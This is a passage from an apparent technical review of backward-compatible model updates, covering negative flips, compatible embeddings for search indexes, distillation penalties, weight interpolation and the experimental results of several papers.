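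They tested the idea in an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and asking for a computed answer earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice therefore earned nothing on average. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that workers could learn, such as "blue and square".

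Suppose a worker knows that rule and accepts advice only on the 80 objects in every 100 that are not blue squares, earning $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%. If the 15 remaining mistakes are all on blue squares, a worker who keeps the same habit still earns $3.20. If they are all on other objects, the worker earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20.

The update came halfway through the game's 150 rounds. Teams did better after a compatible update, but after an incompatible one they did worse than teams whose AI had not improved, because workers had to learn a new rule. Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself. A doctor might use medical knowledge to notice bad advice, so the effect could be smaller in a hospital.

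Their remedy changes the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right

With a penalty weight of λ = 1, a case that the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong. The experiments covered predictions of reoffending, death in hospital and credit default. Without the penalty, retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 produced compatibility scores of only 0.40 to 0.76. The penalty raised the scores, at first with little loss of performance and then with growing losses.

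Srivastava and colleagues tested the same penalty on an image classifier whose new training data had some car and truck labels mixed up. The penalty improved both accuracy and compatibility, possibly because the old model's predictions didn't match the wrong labels, so those examples received no extra weight. Accuracy on cars and trucks was still lower than it would have been with clean data.

### Search indexes

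An image search system stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image, for every image in its collection. It embeds each query in the same way and looks for the nearest stored embeddings. A new embedding model normally makes the stored embeddings useless, so engineers must re-embed the whole collection, which may contain billions of images.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, avoid this by keeping the old model's classifier, the last layer that turned its embeddings into labels. They train the new model to minimise

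loss with a new classifier + λ × loss with the frozen old classifier

The old embeddings of each class lie in the region that the old classifier assigns to that class. If the old classifier also labels the new embeddings correctly, they lie in the same regions, so the system can compare them with the old ones. The second term also solves the problem raised by the rotation argument, because a frozen classifier cannot cancel a rotation of the embeddings as a new classifier can.

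Shen and colleagues trained an old face-recognition model on half the people in a dataset and new models on all of them. The table gives the percentage of searches that found the right person, at a setting that allowed false matches in 1% of searches for people outside the index.

| Model used for queries | Old index | Index rebuilt with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| New, trained independently | 0.0 | 76.9 |
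| New, old classifier applied to old training images | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| New, old classifier extended to all training images | 70.7 | 74.4 |

The best compatible model gained 65% of the possible improvement without rebuilding the index. But if the engineers eventually rebuild it, the compatible model scores 2.5 points below the independent one.

Simpler methods failed. A penalty on the distance between old and new embeddings scored 0.5%, so such a penalty doesn't help unless it keeps the embeddings close. An adaptation of Li and Hoiem's Learning without Forgetting scored 59.3%, no better than keeping the old model. The old-classifier method also failed (17.7%) when the new model could output only positive numbers, because the old embeddings also used negative ones.

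This training requires the old classifier, which a company may not release. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier's class scores as the embedding. Two independently trained models may organise their internal features differently, but if they list their classes in the same order, the first score is for class 1 in both.

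The method subtracts the average from each list of scores, then scales the list to length 1. With three classes, confident answers of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles. Subtracting the average of 1/3 gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which are 120° apart. The angle shrinks as the number of classes grows, so a fixed formula realigns the embeddings when an update adds classes. Ricci and colleagues prove that the result meets Shen and colleagues' definition of compatibility on average if each new model groups images of the same class more tightly than the last.

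The method needs no special training and performs competitively with methods that do. But the embeddings grow with the number of classes, so large collections store only the highest scores. The index must also contain class scores from the start, or its owners will need the old classifier to convert it.

### Fewer negative flips

A model that works with an old index can still make errors that the old model did not. *Positive-Congruent Training* reports that Shen and colleagues' method barely changed the rate of these errors (the negative flip rate), which was 6.39% compared with 6.44% for ordinary training. The comparison used two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

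The study also tried Bansal and colleagues' penalty. Flips fell only to 5.72% on ImageNet, and on a dataset of plants and animals they rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. Focal distillation, which penalises changes in the logits, or raw scores, worked much better:

penalty on each example = (α + β × [old model was right]) × ½ ‖new logits − old logits‖²

The bracket is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the new model imitates the old one six times as strongly on examples the old one got right. This reduced flips on ImageNet to 2.35%.

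Bansal and colleagues had instead found that imitating the old model worked worse than their penalty. They blame the old model's inaccurate and badly calibrated probabilities, which is plausible because that model had trained on only 200 examples. On ImageNet, the old network was as accurate as the new one, so it was a much better model to imitate.

### The price in corrected errors

Imitating an old model might also preserve its mistakes. The ImageNet results allow a direct test, because the number of old errors that an update corrects equals the fall in total errors plus the negative flips. The last column below gives that sum. All figures are percentages of all test images, first with ordinary training and then with focal distillation.

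| Update | Error of new model | Negative flips | Old errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.3 → 30.5 | 6.4 → 2.4 | 6.4 → 2.1 |
| Larger network | 25.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 2.9 | 9.3 → 6.6 |
| Different, more accurate design | 22.9 → 23.8 | 4.0 → 2.6 | 11.4 → 9.0 |
| Larger network and more training data | 23.8 → 27.9 | 3.6 → 2.4 | 15.1 → 10.2 |

The objection is correct for this method. When the new network was no better than the old one, the method lost about one correction for each flip it prevented. In the last row, it lost more than four per flip, and the update lost about a third of its improvement in accuracy. Imitating the old model for compatibility therefore sacrifices the most corrections per prevented flip when the new model is much better.

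The flip rate was higher when the new model imitated only the old model's right answers (5.25%, with α = 0 and β = 1) than when it imitated all answers equally (3.90%). According to the study, this is because a network must learn the old model's behavior from all the examples to reproduce any part of it reliably.

Averaging the predictions of several networks can avoid this trade-off, because many flips come from the randomness of training and averaging cancels some of that randomness. When both the old and the new model were groups of 16 networks of the same design, flips fell to 1.70% and error to 26.0%, even though the new group was trained without reference to the old one. However, each prediction takes 16 times as much computation.

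Old errors are also sometimes worth keeping. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that if a new model cannot give the right answer, it should give the same wrong answer as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it. They therefore also count cases where one wrong answer replaces another. Keeping an error makes sense when a program corrects for it, but much less when a user trusts every answer. Srivastava and colleagues note that when the stakes are low, it may be better to accept some incompatibility to gain accuracy.

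### Cheaper ways to reduce flips

Adding classes to a classifier causes many flips, because each new class competes with the old ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the score of every new class during training. Suppose an image of an old class scores 3 for the right answer and 2 for a new class, and the constant is 2. The new class's score becomes 4, so training has to raise the old class's score relative to it. Removing the constant after training leaves the old class with a larger lead.

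On its own, this would leave the new classes poorly learned. The method therefore also trains the model to imitate the old model and an independently trained new one, giving each more weight where it is right. The results below are percentages on ImageNet. ELODI is an earlier method that trains one network to imitate a group of networks.

| Training | Error on old classes | Error on all classes | Negative flips |
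|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25.6 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.9 | 9.2 |
| Focal distillation | 28.0 | 34.7 | 7.6 |
| ELODI | 27.3 | 32.1 | 7.6 |
| Margin-preserving | 24.7 | 32.8 | 6.1 |

Margin-preserving training cut flips by a third without raising the overall error. Error on the old classes fell by 3.7 points while overall error barely changed, so error on the new classes must have risen. The method also requires training an extra model.

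A still simpler method mixes the weights of the two versions. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start the new model from the old one's weights, train it on the old and new data together, and then calculate

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

They tested this on classifiers of banking queries, news articles and requests to a voice assistant. The method reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three while matching the accuracy of a normally updated model. In all but one experiment, some value of α above zero reduced flips without lowering accuracy, though engineers would have to find that value for each update. The method also gave a better balance of flips and accuracy than elastic weight consolidation or distillation. The models trained on all the old data, so the experiments also show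 that even complete replay does not prevent negative flips.

Mixing old and new weights is safe only if both versions organise their features in the same way. In the steering example, suppose the encoder's last layer is linear and the update swapped that layer's two outputs. Averaging the old and new weights equally would produce the collapsed encoder, which no policy can use because it outputs (0.5, 0.5) where the old encoder gave either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9).

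MUSCLE deals with the replacement of a whole language model. Engineers first train a new adapter for their task on the new model, as they would anyway. They then train it further to imitate the new model on each token it already predicts correctly and the old model on the rest. Echterhoff and colleagues report up to 40% fewer negative flips in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, while keeping most of the performance gain. The application does not need the old model after training. But training compares the models' probabilities token by token, so both must use the same vocabulary, which a new release may change.

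### Penalties on a policy's outputs

*RAIL* trains an encoder and a policy in turns. While the encoder trains, the policy stays fixed, and a penalty discourages any change in the policy's outputs for the same observations. The encoder can still change in ways that don't affect those outputs. In the steering example, it could change (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.0) because the difference is still 0.8, but swapping the numbers would incur the penalty.

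The study removed only this penalty to isolate its effect. The results below are success rates for the first three tasks and total reward for the last, a simulated running robot.

| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden corner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding obstacles with a narrow view | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Collecting health items | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Running | 2,510 | 2,343 |

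The penalty clearly mattered on one task, but on the running task, the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs without it. The policy also trained again after each round of encoder updates, so the experiment shows that the penalty can help two parts learn together, but not that a permanently frozen policy would keep working after encoder updates.

The penalty also misses changes in the size of the policy's outputs, because it compares only their direction. If the raw scores for two actions changed from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the penalty would not increase, but the probability of the first action would rise from 73% to 88%.

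### Repeated updates and unknown users

Most of these methods compare a new version only with the one before it, so new errors can add up over several updates. Ten updates with a negative flip rate of 2% each could break up to 20% of all cases for a component built on the first version, though some of those cases would probably flip back. RAIL has a similar weakness because it takes a new reference copy of the encoder before each round, so small changes can accumulate.

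Shen and colleagues tested a chain of three face-recognition models, trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, each compatible with the one before. On the index built by the first model, searches succeeded 22.6% of the time when the first model encoded the queries, 39.0% when the second did and 36.1% when the third did. The third model was therefore compatible with the first without having been trained against it, but it did slightly worse than the second despite being a better model. With a rebuilt index, an independently trained third model reached 76.9%, so keeping an old index eventually loses most of the benefit of new models. Ricci and colleagues avoid such a chain by using class scores as embeddings, and report substantial improvements over other methods when there are many updates.

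Compatibility is harder to maintain for users the developers don't know. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an update that is compatible with one person's expectations from one that is compatible with everyone's. The second kind protects unknown users because it must keep every right answer the old version gave, but it is rarely achievable in practice. Developers could instead explain to users what has changed, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this would work for frequent updates, and it is impossible for undeclared consumers.

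Even an update with no negative flips protects only those who use the model's final answers. It could still break a program that reads confidence scores or a safety monitor that reads activations, although the monitor's owners might be able to realign it afterwards. Developers also count flips on their own test cases, so they can miss failures on inputs that come only from users they don't know about.
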